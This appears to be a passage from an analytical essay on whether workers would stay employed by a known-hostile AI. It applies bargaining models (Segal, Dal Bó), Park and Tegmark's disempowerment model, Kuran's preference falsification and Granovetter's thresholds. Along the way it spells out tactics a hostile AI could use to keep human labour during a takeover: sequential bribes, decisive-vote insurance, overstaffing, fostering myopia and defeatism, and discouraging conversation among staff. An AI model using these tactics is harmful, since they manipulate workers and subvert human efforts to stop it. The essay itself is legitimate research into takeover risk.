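These sums were all small, and people might put up with much more guilt to keep a salary that pays the rent than to earn ten euros. The harm was small too, and a worker who would fool a stranger for three francs might refuse to help destroy her own country. The Swiss wage data do cover whole careers, but other people, not the workers, called those industries immoral, and somebody who makes rifles may be proud of it. Workers who know that their employer is hostile to humanity would find it much harder to disagree with the public about their work.

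A bigger difference is that the participants were never in danger themselves. The harm fell on mice, sick children, strangers or the climate, and somebody who didn't care about them had no reason to turn down the money. A hostile AI would threaten its own workers and their families, so even the most callous workers would have a reason to want it to fail. The second premise is therefore probably safer to assume than the experiments alone suggest.

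Workers could want the AI to fail and still stay, since one refusal in a large workforce would barely change its odds. Some people in Zurich stayed out of the jobs because they disliked taking part, which doesn't depend on the odds. None of these studies tested whether that dislike grows when people's own children are among the victims. It may well, since taking wages from something that threatens their children could feel like a betrayal. But a parent could also conclude that her leaving won't affect whether the AI wins, and that she needs the wages to feed her children in the meantime.

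How soon workers expected the AI to turn on them would probably affect whether they stayed. If they expected it within months, savings would be worth little and a wage would be much less attractive. If they expected the AI to need them for another ten years, their pay would support a fairly normal life in the meantime, and they could easily put the disaster out of mind. An AI that wanted to keep its staff would have good reason to encourage the second belief, even among people who already knew it was hostile.

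## How an employer can buy workers off one at a time

An employer that wants to keep its staff can choose whom to approach, in what order and on what terms, rather than offering everyone the same wage and waiting to see who turns up. Economists study such choices under the name "contracting with externalities", where an externality is a deal's effect on people outside it. A worker who signs on with a hostile power helps it win, which harms her and her colleagues, including any who refused.

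Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, set out a general model in which one party makes offers to many. If a worker expects everyone else to accept, she will accept too as long as:

payment ≥ her payoff if she alone refuses − her payoff, before the payment, if everyone accepts

Both payoffs on the right already include the harm from her colleagues' signatures, so that harm cancels out. The employer only has to compensate her for the harm her own signature does to her. Suppose a million workers each have $2 million at stake, and each signature costs every worker $2. An offer of $3 is then enough to get each of them to sign, and once they all have, each has gained $3 and lost $2 million.

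Segal showed that in such cases the number of people who sign is never lower than would be best for everyone involved, including the employer, and is often higher. One of his examples is the "yellow dog" contract, in which workers promised not to join a union that would have strengthened them all.

A contract could in principle make each person's reply decisive, for instance by taking effect only if everyone accepts. But Segal found that this stops working in large groups if each reply has even a small chance of going wrong, for example by getting lost in the mail. Among a million people, at least one reply would almost certainly go wrong, so each person can assume that their own reply won't change the outcome, as the technician did.

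### Three workers and three dollars

In a small group, each person's choice can affect the outcome, but an employer can still buy workers off by making its offers in sequence. Take three workers, Ana, Ben and Carla, and a hostile employer that survives only if at least two of them work for it. If it survives, each of the three loses $12,000, whether or not they worked for it. Survival is worth $27,000 to the employer, so it can't afford the $36,000 that would compensate all three. (The proportions come from Duke University's *Exclusive dealing* (2015), lecture slides about a monopolist that signs up customers to keep out a rival.) The employer approaches Ana, then Ben, then Carla. Each knows the earlier decisions, and signatures are binding.

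Carla chooses last. If only one of the others has signed, her signature decides the outcome. She will want a little over $12,000 for it, and the employer will pay.

Ben can foresee this. If Ana has signed and he refuses, the employer will pay Carla to sign and he will lose $12,000 anyway, so he might as well sign for $1. If Ana has refused, the employer needs both Ben and Carla, and each will want a little over $12,000. The total of about $24,000 is still less than $27,000, so the employer will pay that too.

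Ana therefore knows that the employer will survive even if she refuses. She signs for $1, as do Ben and then Carla, whose signature no longer matters. The employer has spent $3, and each worker is $11,999 worse off, even though nobody deceived them and none of them made a mistake.

Ana would have had more power if the employer had valued its survival at only $20,000. It wouldn't have paid enough to buy off both Ben and Carla after she refused, so it would have had to pay her a little over $12,000. Ben and Carla would still have got $1 each. A hostile AI would presumably value its survival at far more than it would have to pay, so its workers would be in the weaker position.

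Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, tried a two-person version on 198 students in Copenhagen. If both people in Ana and Ben's position refused, they earned 500 points each. If either accepted, they each earned 165, plus any payment they had accepted. Someone whose choice decided the outcome should therefore want at least 335 points, but in theory whoever gets the first offer should settle for 0 or 1. Sequential offers succeeded more often than simultaneous ones, but the students making the offers had to pay substantial amounts. Boone and colleagues had suspected this would happen, because people in other bargaining experiments often turn down insulting offers even when it costs them money.

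Talking to one another also helps, up to a point. In a related experiment, *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) found that people who could talk before deciding got better terms and were harder to exploit, even though nothing they said was binding. But exploitation became more frequent again when the person making the offers could offer people different terms.

An equal-pay rule would take away that option. If Ana's employer had to make all three the same offer at the same moment, it could be sure of success only if it offered each more than $12,000, which it can't afford. All three might still sign for $1 if each expected the other two to sign. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied such rules and found that their effects depend on whether people become more or less eager to accept as others accept.

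Better coordination may only delay workers' giving in. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, assumed that people never fail to coordinate, but that holdouts' alternatives get worse as others sign. In their model, an unwelcome employer makes good offers to a first group, then offers the rest, one by one, terms close to the worst they could get anywhere. If it can keep making offers to the same people, they can hold out for a while but eventually give in. An AI taking over more and more of the economy would worsen its workers' alternatives in much the same way.

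These models assume that people can't back out after signing, but most workers can quit. If Ana could leave as soon as Ben refused, the employer might have to buy her off again. It would therefore want workers to do things they can't undo. For example, a technician who lets the AI record how she makes repairs can resign afterwards, but the AI keeps the recording.

### A reward that nobody collects

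An employer that can make a clever enough promise can approach everyone at once instead of in sequence. In Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004; journal version 2007), three neighbors vote on whether to sell a shared green space to a developer. The sale would hurt all of them, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote decides the outcome.

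Ana's employer could do the same, offering each worker $1 for working, plus $12,000 if it would have failed without that person. Her payoffs in dollars would then be:

| | Neither of the others works | One of them works | Both work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana works | 1 | 1 | −11,999 |
| Ana refuses | 0 | 0 | −12,000 |

Working is $1 better in every column, so she works, and Ben and Carla do too. The technician's only selfish reason to refuse was the chance of being decisive, and this employer has insured its workers against that. Since all three work, none of them is decisive, so the employer owes only $3 and pays nothing on the insurance.

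Dal Bó shows that this works on a group of any size, as long as the employer can do without at least one member. If it needs everybody, each person who works is decisive, so it has to compensate them all. Talk alone doesn't help the workers, because each gains by breaking a promise to refuse.

The trick relies on the employer keeping its word. It also assumes that the employer can see what everyone did and pay each person accordingly, that the workers care about the outcome but not about their own part in it, and that they can't make binding agreements with one another.

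Ordinary wages don't satisfy the assumption about payment, because nobody's pay depends on whether their presence was decisive. If the employer can offer only a fixed sum for working, it must fully compensate two of the three workers to be certain of success, which costs about $24,000. In larger groups where a majority is enough, it must likewise compensate a bare majority. An employer willing to risk failure could offer just $1, which may still be enough if the workers all expect one another to turn up.

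Judging by the Zurich experiments, the assumption that workers don't mind taking part is probably false for many of them. Suppose guilt, or the contempt of the neighbors, makes working $6,000 worse for each worker whatever the outcome. The employer must then pay each a little over $6,000, so the bill rises from $3 to about $18,000. Dal Bó uses the same distinction to explain when votes should be secret. If voters care mostly about the result, secrecy helps because it stops a briber from checking how each person voted. Publicity helps if they care mostly about being seen to do the right thing. Workers can't hide from their employer whether they came to work, so they have less to lose by letting everyone else know too.

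Binding agreements would help more. If Ana, Ben and Carla could agree beforehand that anyone who works must pay a large fine to anyone who refuses, they could make buying them off as expensive as they liked. But they would need enough money to pay the fines and someone to enforce the agreement. Dal Bó suggests that legislators have political parties partly for this purpose. A union with power over its members could do the same for workers, as could a joint pledge backed by deposits.

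The promise also becomes harder to believe as the group grows. Suppose the employer needs 500,000 of its million workers, each of whom has $2 million at stake. If exactly 500,000 turned up, each would be decisive, and the employer would owe them $1 trillion in total. If one more turned up, none would be decisive, and it would owe them about $500,000 in total. Workers would have to believe that the employer could pay the larger sum, that it would, and that it would count honestly. An earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2000), found that doubts about the briber's promises can reduce its influence, while a reputation for being rich can save it money.

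### Whom to pay, and how many

Even with simple payments, an employer can save money by paying more people than it needs. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) assume that nobody knows how strongly anyone else objects to the outcome. The buyer offers a fixed sum for each vote and wants to be certain of winning, even if the voters settle on the voting pattern that is worst for it.

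Suppose each worker in Ana's group could lose anything from nothing to $12,000, with every amount equally likely. If the employer makes offers to only two workers, it needs both to accept, so it must offer each of them enough to cover the full $12,000 loss, for a total of $24,000.

If it makes offers to all three, each worker matters only if exactly one of the other two accepts. Say everyone whose loss is below a fraction v of the maximum accepts. The chance of exactly one acceptance is then 2v(1 − v), so a worker right at the cutoff expects her own acceptance to cost her:

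$12,000 × v × 2v(1 − v)

This reaches its maximum of $3,556 when v is two-thirds. If the employer offers each worker slightly more than that, all three are certain to accept, for a total of about $10,700, which is less than half the price of two.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan is generally to pay for at least about 50 percent more votes than the buyer needs, unless the group is too small for that. The total cost also grows more slowly than the group. In a large group with losses spread evenly, as here, each member's chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times larger would cost only about ten times as much.

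A hostile employer would therefore have a reason to overstaff. Extra staff make each worker less decisive to the outcome, which lowers the pay needed to overcome objections to that outcome but does nothing about guilt. The electricians in the substation example objected to the work itself, so each extra one still cost more than the one before.

Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out the best order for an employer to make offers if it is pessimistic about how people will respond. The employer makes the first person an offer worth accepting whatever the others do, the second an offer worth accepting once the first has accepted, and so on. For public goods and public "bads", it should begin with the people who care least about the outcome, however important their contributions are.

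Suppose the first worker to sign would raise the hostile power's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and the second would raise it by another 10. Its survival would cost Dev $10,000 and Ellen $40,000. If the employer starts with Dev, it has to pay him $2,000 and Ellen $4,000. If it starts with Ellen, it has to pay her $8,000 and Dev $1,000. Starting with Dev, who has less to lose, saves the employer $3,000.

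For this to work, Ellen has to know about Dev's offer. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium when offers are private and people hold "passive" beliefs, meaning that someone who gets an unexpected offer still assumes everyone else got the expected one. An unusually generous offer to Dev can't discourage Ellen if it doesn't change what she thinks he will do. The paper mentions labor relations as one area where this applies.

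Secret pay deals don't necessarily protect workers, though. In the game that Boone and colleagues used, theory predicts that two people with private offers and passive beliefs will both give in for no money, because each assumes that the other has given in. Students who got private offers in their experiment gave in about as often as with other simultaneous offers, and for less money than when everyone had to get the same offer.

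### Divided resistance

An employer can also gain by keeping groups of workers apart. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers and people who want to let it. The resistance has m parts, its opponents have n parts, and the opponents are s times as strong overall. The two sides fight a series of battles, and the resistance wins each one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k = sm ÷ n. It wins the conflict once it is n battles ahead, and loses once it is m battles behind. Its overall chance of winning is:

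q = (1 − kᵐ) ÷ (1 − kᵐ⁺ⁿ)

If k is exactly 1, the chance is m ÷ (m + n). Against a single, united opponent (n = 1), the formula gives:

| Parts in the resistance | Opponent a quarter as strong | Opponent twice as strong |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 3 | 85% | 17% |

Splitting up makes each part weaker, but it also means the opponent has to get further ahead to win. That can be worth it against a weak opponent, but Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity always gives the best chance against a strong enough one.

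Unity has a price, however, and in their model any member can veto it. A member supports it if:

(b ÷ c) × (increase in q) ÷ (eʳ − 1) ≥ 1

Here c is what unity costs her now, b is what victory would be worth to her each year, and r is her annual discount rate. Suppose unity costs the technician $5,000, victory would be worth $20,000 a year, and merging two parts would raise the chance of winning from 24 to 33 percent. If r is 0.05, the left side is about 7.4, so she supports the merger. If r is 0.5, it is about 0.6, so she vetoes it.

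Park and Tegmark call this impatience myopia, and they name four other reasons for holding back. Naivety is underestimating the harm the opponent would do. Collaborationism is believing that one would gain from its victory. Defeatism is thinking the opponent too strong for unity to help, and complacency is thinking it too weak for unity to be necessary.

Workers who know that an AI is hostile should be less prone to naivety, and collaborationists are the convinced workers who have already taken its side. The most likely problems among paid workers are therefore myopia and defeatism. An AI could encourage myopia by paying well now, and defeatism by making its victory look inevitable.

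The model is about AI taking people's jobs, and it hasn't been tested on people who work for an AI they know to be hostile. Park and Tegmark call their historical support preliminary. In one of their cases, they argue that Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group that packaging companies created, divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter at once from those who wanted less packaging. Some workers can also refuse together without the whole workforce's consent, so the model's veto probably makes unity look harder than it would be.

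### Whether workers could trust the AI

People wouldn't need to trust an AI much to work for it by the day. If it didn't pay them on Monday evening, they could stay home on Tuesday and would have lost only a day's wages. Ana also didn't need to trust her employer to believe that it would buy off Ben and Carla if she refused, because doing so would have been in its interest. A reward for decisive workers takes more trust, since the employer would rather keep the money once they have done the work. A pension that workers lose if they quit also takes more trust.

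The most valuable thing a hostile AI could offer its workers is good treatment after it becomes self-sufficient, which is one of the promises in Shulman's bargaining scenario. By then it would need nothing from them, so it would not have to keep the promise. It might do so anyway if it valued honesty for its own sake, but the workers would have to believe this about an AI whose other goals they knew to be hostile.

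If everyone knew when the AI would become self-sufficient, it might find it hard to promise even wages credibly. Suppose the date is exactly 120 months away and the AI pays at the end of each month. It has no reason to pay for the last month, because it will never need these workers again. They expect this, so they won't work that month. The AI then has no reason to pay for month 119 either, since the workers will leave after it however well the AI treats them. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so nobody would start work at all.

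The AI can get around workers' distrust of its promise to pay almost completely by paying in advance. If it pays every morning, it risks only a day's wages on each person who takes the money and leaves. But it can't deliver safety in advance. It could give people land, weapons or stores of food, but it might take them back once it was self-sufficient. Real protection would be something like a switch that let people shut down its data centers, which would leave the AI dependent on them in a new way.

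Reputation could also lead the AI to keep its promises while it still needs to hire people. Dal Bó assumes that a briber keeps its promises, and justifies this by pointing out that large corporations may deal with one legislature after another for decades. Similarly, an AI that cheated miners in Chile would find it harder to hire miners in Peru. Once it was self-sufficient, though, it would have little reason to care what people thought of it, unless some state or rival AI could still punish it for breaking its word.

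Some workers may care too little about the distant future for the promise to matter. Somebody who counts each year as half as important as the year before would treat a $2 million loss in ten years as a loss of about $2,000 today. That is less than the $5,000 the technician would lose by refusing, so with this outlook she would keep working even if she were certain that refusing would defeat the AI. Few people are that impatient, but the AI could employ those who are without promising them anything beyond their wages.

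In practice nobody would know the date exactly, and the backward reasoning requires a known last month. If there is a 1 percent chance that this month is the last, an AI that doesn't pay saves one month's wages but has a 99 percent chance of losing workers it still needs, so it would do better to pay. However, the AI would probably know more than its workers about how close it was to self-sufficiency, and it could stop paying as soon as it no longer needed them.

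Distrust would deter people who hoped to prosper under the AI's rule much more than it would deter paid workers, who could believe none of its promises about the future and still work each day for cash.

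## Hidden opposition: what workers say and what they want

To their colleagues, workers who hope a hostile AI fails look much like workers who hope it wins, because both come to work every day. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi on opposition under Hitler: "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?" Even if nearly everyone at a power station wanted the AI to fail, each of them could think the others were content, and keep working there partly for that reason.

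*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this uncertainty to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran lost power, the CIA judged his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion.

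### Reputation and integrity

Kuran's model has a government and an opposition. Political positions run from 0, the government's, to 1, the opposition's. Each person has a private preference x and a public preference y on this scale. People choose y to get the most from:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that a public position brings. N is the value of integrity. It is highest when the public position, y, equals the private preference, x, and falls as the gap between them widens, which is why preference falsification hurts.

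To keep things simple, Kuran assumes that everyone ends up publicly backing one camp or the other. Let S be the share of the public that a person expects to back the opposition, with influential people counting for more. The two choices are then worth:

- backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the reputational rewards in each camp. Both grow with the size of the camp, because supporters give one another company, help and a sense of importance. A person will therefore back the opposition when:

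N(x) − N(1 − x) ≥ f(1 − S) − F(S)

The left side is the integrity she gains by backing the opposition, which rises with her private discontent. The right side is the reputational advantage of backing the government. This advantage falls as S rises, because the government's camp shrinks and the opposition's grows, so less discontent is enough to outweigh it.

Suppose the value of integrity is N(x) = $10,000 × x, and each camp's reward is $1,000 plus $8,000 times its share of the public. A person then backs the opposition if x, her private preference for it, is at least 0.9 − 0.8S, where S is the share of the public she expects to back it. That threshold is 0.9 if she expects nobody else to back the opposition and 0.5 if she expects half the country to.

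Kuran's formula leaves out how much she would gain from a better government. This is deliberate, and the reason is the same as Tullock's. In the model, no one person's choice decides the outcome, and nobody imagines that theirs does. Opposition can still grow, because each person who changes sides makes it slightly more rewarding for everyone else to do the same. This argument would hold even if the technician's chance of defeating the AI were zero instead of one in a million.

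Tullock's rebels, unlike Kuran's, lose no integrity by pretending to support a side they dislike. They join the opposition as soon as the rewards favor it, even if they detest it. Kuran points out that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great personal risk after he had fallen. His model can explain this, since the people who liked the Shah most would have lost the most integrity by pretending not to.

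Some evidence suggests that expectations matter in the way Kuran assumed. *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (Kurzman, 2004) cites surveys of a Dutch union movement in the 1970s, West German opponents of nuclear power in the 1980s and East Germans in 1989. In all three, people who expected bigger protests were more likely to take part. But this may be only because people who are keen to protest are optimistic about turnout. The Hong Kong experiment, which changed people's expectations directly, found the opposite effect.

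### When the choice is about work

Kuran's model is about declaring an opinion. Refusing to work is an act, and it costs a wage as well as a reputation. If refusing costs the technician $5,000, as before, she will do it when:

N(x) − N(1 − x) ≥ f(1 − S) − F(S) + $5,000

With the same invented numbers, she refuses to work for the AI only if her private preference is at least 1.15 − 0.8S. The table compares this with the minimum for condemning the AI aloud. The first column is the share of colleagues she expects to do the same as her in each case.

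| Expected share of colleagues | Private preference needed to condemn the AI | Private preference needed to refuse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.90 | nobody refuses |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The people who dislike the AI most would condemn it even if nobody else did, but none of them would be the first to refuse to work for it. A workforce could therefore reach a point where everyone openly condemns the AI but keeps working for it.

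Kuran also assumed that people differ only in their private preferences. Among workers who know that an AI is hostile, nearly all except the convinced would probably have a private preference close to 1, and they would differ mainly in how much money they would lose by refusing. At a private preference of exactly 1, the technician refuses once she expects about 19 percent of her colleagues to refuse. A colleague with savings, who would lose only $1,000, refuses at once. A colleague with debts, who would lose $12,000, waits until the expected share reaches 62.5 percent.

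The technician's decision depends as much on guilt as on money. If she valued her integrity at $13,000, she would refuse even if nobody else did. People probably feel guiltier about doing something they think is wrong than about saying something they don't believe, and the Zurich experiments suggest that a minority feel this strongly about it.

The technician's colleagues know that the AI is hostile and can guess that she wants it to fail, but they can't tell how much she would give up to make that happen. They learn little from her turning up each morning, because anyone who needs the money would do the same, or from her complaints, because she may lose nothing by complaining. They would find out only if she quit, and by then she would already have given up her job.

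Hiding an opinion for long enough can also change it. *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) describes Kuran's later work on how people who keep expressing a false preference sometimes come to hold it, which spares them the discomfort of lying. If a hostile AI had its staff praise it every morning, some who worked for it only for the pay might come to believe what they were saying.

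### Other reasons for silence

Preference falsification is only one possible explanation when a crew of twenty keeps working and nobody objects. An operator falsifies her preferences if she wants the AI to fail but, for fear of losing her job, tells her supervisor she is glad to have it.

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what other people think or do. Falsification often produces it, since people tend to believe what their colleagues say, but it can also arise without anyone lying. If the operator and her colleagues all want to leave but never bring up the subject, each could conclude that she is the only one.

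Ross and Wang complain that researchers fail to distinguish people who conceal a definite opinion from people who may never have formed one. Students who drink heavily because they overestimate how much other students drink are a classic case of pluralistic ignorance, and they may never have formed a view about what everyone ought to do. Ross and Wang expect such habits to fade slowly as better information spreads. They expect sudden reversals when people who have been concealing a definite opinion discover how many others share it. Workers who knew their employer was hostile would have definite opinions, so if their behavior changed at all, it would be more likely to change suddenly.

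In an informational cascade, people copy others because they think the others know something. Workers might all know that the AI is hostile without knowing whether a walkout would hurt it. Suppose each operator has a private hint about this that is right two-thirds of the time, and no other evidence. The first two operators have hints that a walkout would fail, so they stay, and everyone sees them stay. The third has a hint that it would succeed, but two hints against one make failure twice as likely as success, so she stays too. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so the whole crew's decision rests on the first two hints. If a walkout would have succeeded, there was a 1 in 9 chance that both of those hints were wrong. These operators believe that a walkout wouldn't work, so they aren't hiding a wish to join one.

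Finally, some workers may be sincerely indifferent. A contractor who plans to retire in two years, has no children and doesn't much care who runs the world after he dies has no hidden opposition to reveal. He won't change his mind if he learns that his colleagues are unhappy, though he might if they stop speaking to him.

A secret ballot would distinguish the indifferent contractor from the frightened operator, but the crew would have to trust whoever ran it. An employer could run one for its own benefit. *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the East European revolutions of 1989, mentions a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion. Every issue reminded researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". An AI that surveyed its staff and kept the answers to itself would likewise know its weak points while the workers did not.

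### Slow work and secret work

Some workers would turn up, say nothing and do the job slowly or badly. Kuran's model doesn't cover this behavior, which stops short of refusal, because everyone in the model backs one side or the other and acts accordingly.

Working slowly in secret would hurt the AI directly. If everyone did a fifth less work, the AI would need 25 percent more people to get the same output. But a worker who takes three hours over a one-hour repair has to make it look like an honest delay, and what fools her supervisor will usually fool her colleagues too. They think she has decided to stay, so her sabotage doesn't lead them to expect more refusals.

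A go-slow can even make open refusal less likely. Suppose the technician's private preference is 1 and working slowly would relieve $3,000 of the $10,000 in guilt she feels about working normally. The risk of getting caught costs her $500 on average. Because working slowly makes staying more comfortable, she won't refuse until she expects about 34 percent of her colleagues to refuse, up from 19 percent.

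A go-slow is more useful to the other workers if they can recognize it. When a whole crew starts following every safety rule exactly in the same week, its members will know it isn't a coincidence, even though none of them has admitted anything. An AI that watched each repair through a head camera would probably notice too.

The opposite problem is someone who condemns the AI in public but secretly takes its money. Kuran's model produces such people once the opposition becomes popular. In the example above, if everyone expected everyone else to condemn the AI, somebody with a private preference of 0.2, who mostly wanted it to win, would condemn it too. Kuran thinks revolutionary governments persecute many of their own supporters partly because they know that some of this support is insincere. The crowds that marched against the Shah included people who had done well under him and could expect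 to lose from clerical rule, and the new government had reason to fear they would turn on it just as quickly.

A worker who secretly helps a hostile AI may sincerely want it to fail. He may vote for a stoppage in a secret ballot and still maintain the AI's software from home at night, because he needs the money and thinks his own contribution is too small to matter. He is truthful about wanting the AI to fail but hides his work for it, and he is free riding on the colleagues who have stopped.

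Both kinds of secret helper make a stoppage look stronger than it is. Suppose an AI needs 450 of its 1,000 workers, and 600 announce that they have quit. If 100 of those 600 keep working in secret, the AI has 500 workers and survives, whereas it would fail with only the 400 who openly stayed. Working in secret is hard at a power station, where the neighbors can see who drives through the gate, and much easier in a job done from a laptop. The AI might also gain by revealing that some of the people who claimed to quit are still working, because in the Bonn experiments people became much more willing to take the money once they had seen somebody else take it.

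### How badly people misjudge one another

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured such a misjudgment and then corrected it. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

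Half of the men then learned the true number. At the end, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among those who hadn't learned the number, 23 percent chose the app. Learning the number raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low.

When Bursztyn and colleagues phoned three to five months later, the wives of the men who had learned the truth were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16 percent versus 6 percent) and to have had an interview (about 6 percent versus 1 percent). The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

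The men might have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues included a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 men. In a list experiment, one group sees a list of opinions and reports only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same list plus one sensitive opinion. If the first group agrees with 2.1 opinions on average and the second with 2.9, about 80 percent of people hold the sensitive opinion, but no individual has revealed whether he does. The Saudi list experiment put support for women working at 80 percent, compared with 82 percent when men answered directly, so the men weren't hiding their views from an anonymous survey. They rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who discussed it least had the most mistaken beliefs about other men's views. *Perceptions of Norms about Working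 Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation of support but found quite different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

This is good evidence that people can be unaware that their neighbors agree with them, and that learning one true number can change what they do. It suggests that an employer could keep opposition down just by discouraging conversation. But the men gave up only a gift card, and nobody had threatened to dismiss them. The true number was also encouraging, since 87 percent held the same view.

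A survey about climate change comes closer to asking what people would give up. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would contribute 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, but people guessed, on average, that 43 percent of their compatriots would say the same. According to Our World in Data, they guessed too low in every country. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that people in the United States underestimated support for climate policies by nearly half.

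People can agree in an interview to give 1 percent of their income without having to pay it, however, and many of the 69 percent might not pay. The pessimists could have been wrong about how many others would agree but closer to the truth about how many would actually give.

People also sometimes guess too high. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes a study of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, who underestimated large shares and overestimated small ones. People who don't know the answer and guess near the middle would make the same errors. As the headline indicates, correcting these errors may not lead people to do more about climate change.

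Workers could underestimate how many of their colleagues oppose the AI while overestimating how many would walk out. Suppose 80 percent want the AI to fail but only 3 percent would walk out tomorrow, and their colleagues guess 55 percent and 15 percent. Organizers would have strong reason to publicize the 80 percent figure because it would encourage workers, and the AI would have just as much reason to publicize the 3 percent figure because it would discourage them.

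### Explaining everything afterwards

Explaining workers' behavior by their hidden preferences is suspect when nobody measured those preferences beforehand, because the explanation seems to fit any outcome. If workers walk out, one can say they had secretly wanted to all along, and if they stay, one can say they were content or were still hiding their wish to leave.

Some of Kuran's evidence is open to this objection. Most politically important Iranians hurried to join the Shah's new party, and many later said they had resented doing so. Kuran concedes in a note that people who served a fallen government have a strong incentive to say they did it out of fear. He expects them also to exaggerate their part in the revolution and to claim they lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. Historians add to the distortion by noticing whatever fits the outcome. For example, Marxist accounts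 of 1917 stress the strikes of the preceding decades, although there were far more strikes in the next-to-last decade of Tsarist rule than in the last.

Kurzman thinks that in Iran many preferences changed rather than coming out of hiding. Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal opponent of the Shah, still favored a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978 and joined Khomeini's side in October. A man in Tehran said his wife, by then an Islamist activist, had worried mainly about clothes until a year earlier. Kuran's 1989 model can't describe either change, because it treats private preferences as given. The problem may be smaller for workers who already want an AI to fail, but their thresholds depend on how much they are willing to give up, which could change just as quickly.

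Kuran's theory predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people, and this is his reply to the charge that it explains them only after they happen. *Now Out of Never* makes this prediction, as does *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995). If people conceal what they want, nobody can see how close a society is to revolt, or which event will start one. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gave the example of the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation began the Arab Spring. Dozens of people had set fire to themselves before him without starting a revolution.

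More surprises would be only weak support for the theory, since any theory that gives luck a large part would predict them too. Kuran's better defense is that his model rules some things out. In the model, a rise in private discontent can make a revolution possible, but it can't start one unless something also changes what people expect of others or how the two sides reward them. If misery alone were enough, the worst periods should be the most violent, but Kuran cites a study of France from 1830 to 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent. It would also count against the theory if trustworthy secret polls repeatedly showed that people were happy with their rulers until the week of the revolution. Kuran hoped that researchers would learn to measure private discontent in advance, though he recognized that publishing evidence of high discontent might itself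 start a revolution, or frighten the government into preventing one.

Kurzman doubts that asking people would help, though in principle a pollster could ask whether they support a protest, how big it would have to be for them to join, and how big they expect it to be. In Iran in 1977, he writes, only "heroes, fools, and provocateurs" would have said they were ready for revolution. Most others would have been too afraid to answer, and could not have known what they would do if the whole country rose up. Kurzman, who studies revolutions, says he doesn't know what he would do either.

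Anyone who asked power station workers today whether they would walk out on a hostile AI would have the same difficulty. But Kurzman thinks he could say how many other people would have to join a march in Washington for him to think it worth joining, because he knows what marches are like. Workers could probably give equally useful answers about a one-day strike.

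## Tipping points: how a few refusals can become mass refusal

Suppose each worker at a power station would stay home once a certain share of colleagues did. The average of those shares would be a poor guide to how many workers ended up staying home. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to someone who needs to see 99. The first person starts, the second joins, then the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

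Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with somebody whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everybody else is now waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. He thought newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Granovetter meant his model to cover strikes as well. Workers pay close attention to how many others have committed to striking, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. The examples based on Kuran's model showed how a worker's discontent and debts could set her threshold, whereas Granovetter took thresholds as given and asked what group behavior they would produce.

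### Where refusal settles

If r is the share of workers refusing today, tomorrow's share is:

F(r) = the share of workers whose threshold is r or lower

Refusal stops changing when F(r) = r, meaning that the share refusing equals the share whose thresholds are met. This is an equilibrium. Take a workforce with these thresholds:

| Share of the workforce | Refuses once this share has refused |
|---:|---|
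| 4% | 0% (they refuse whatever others do) |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 16% | never |

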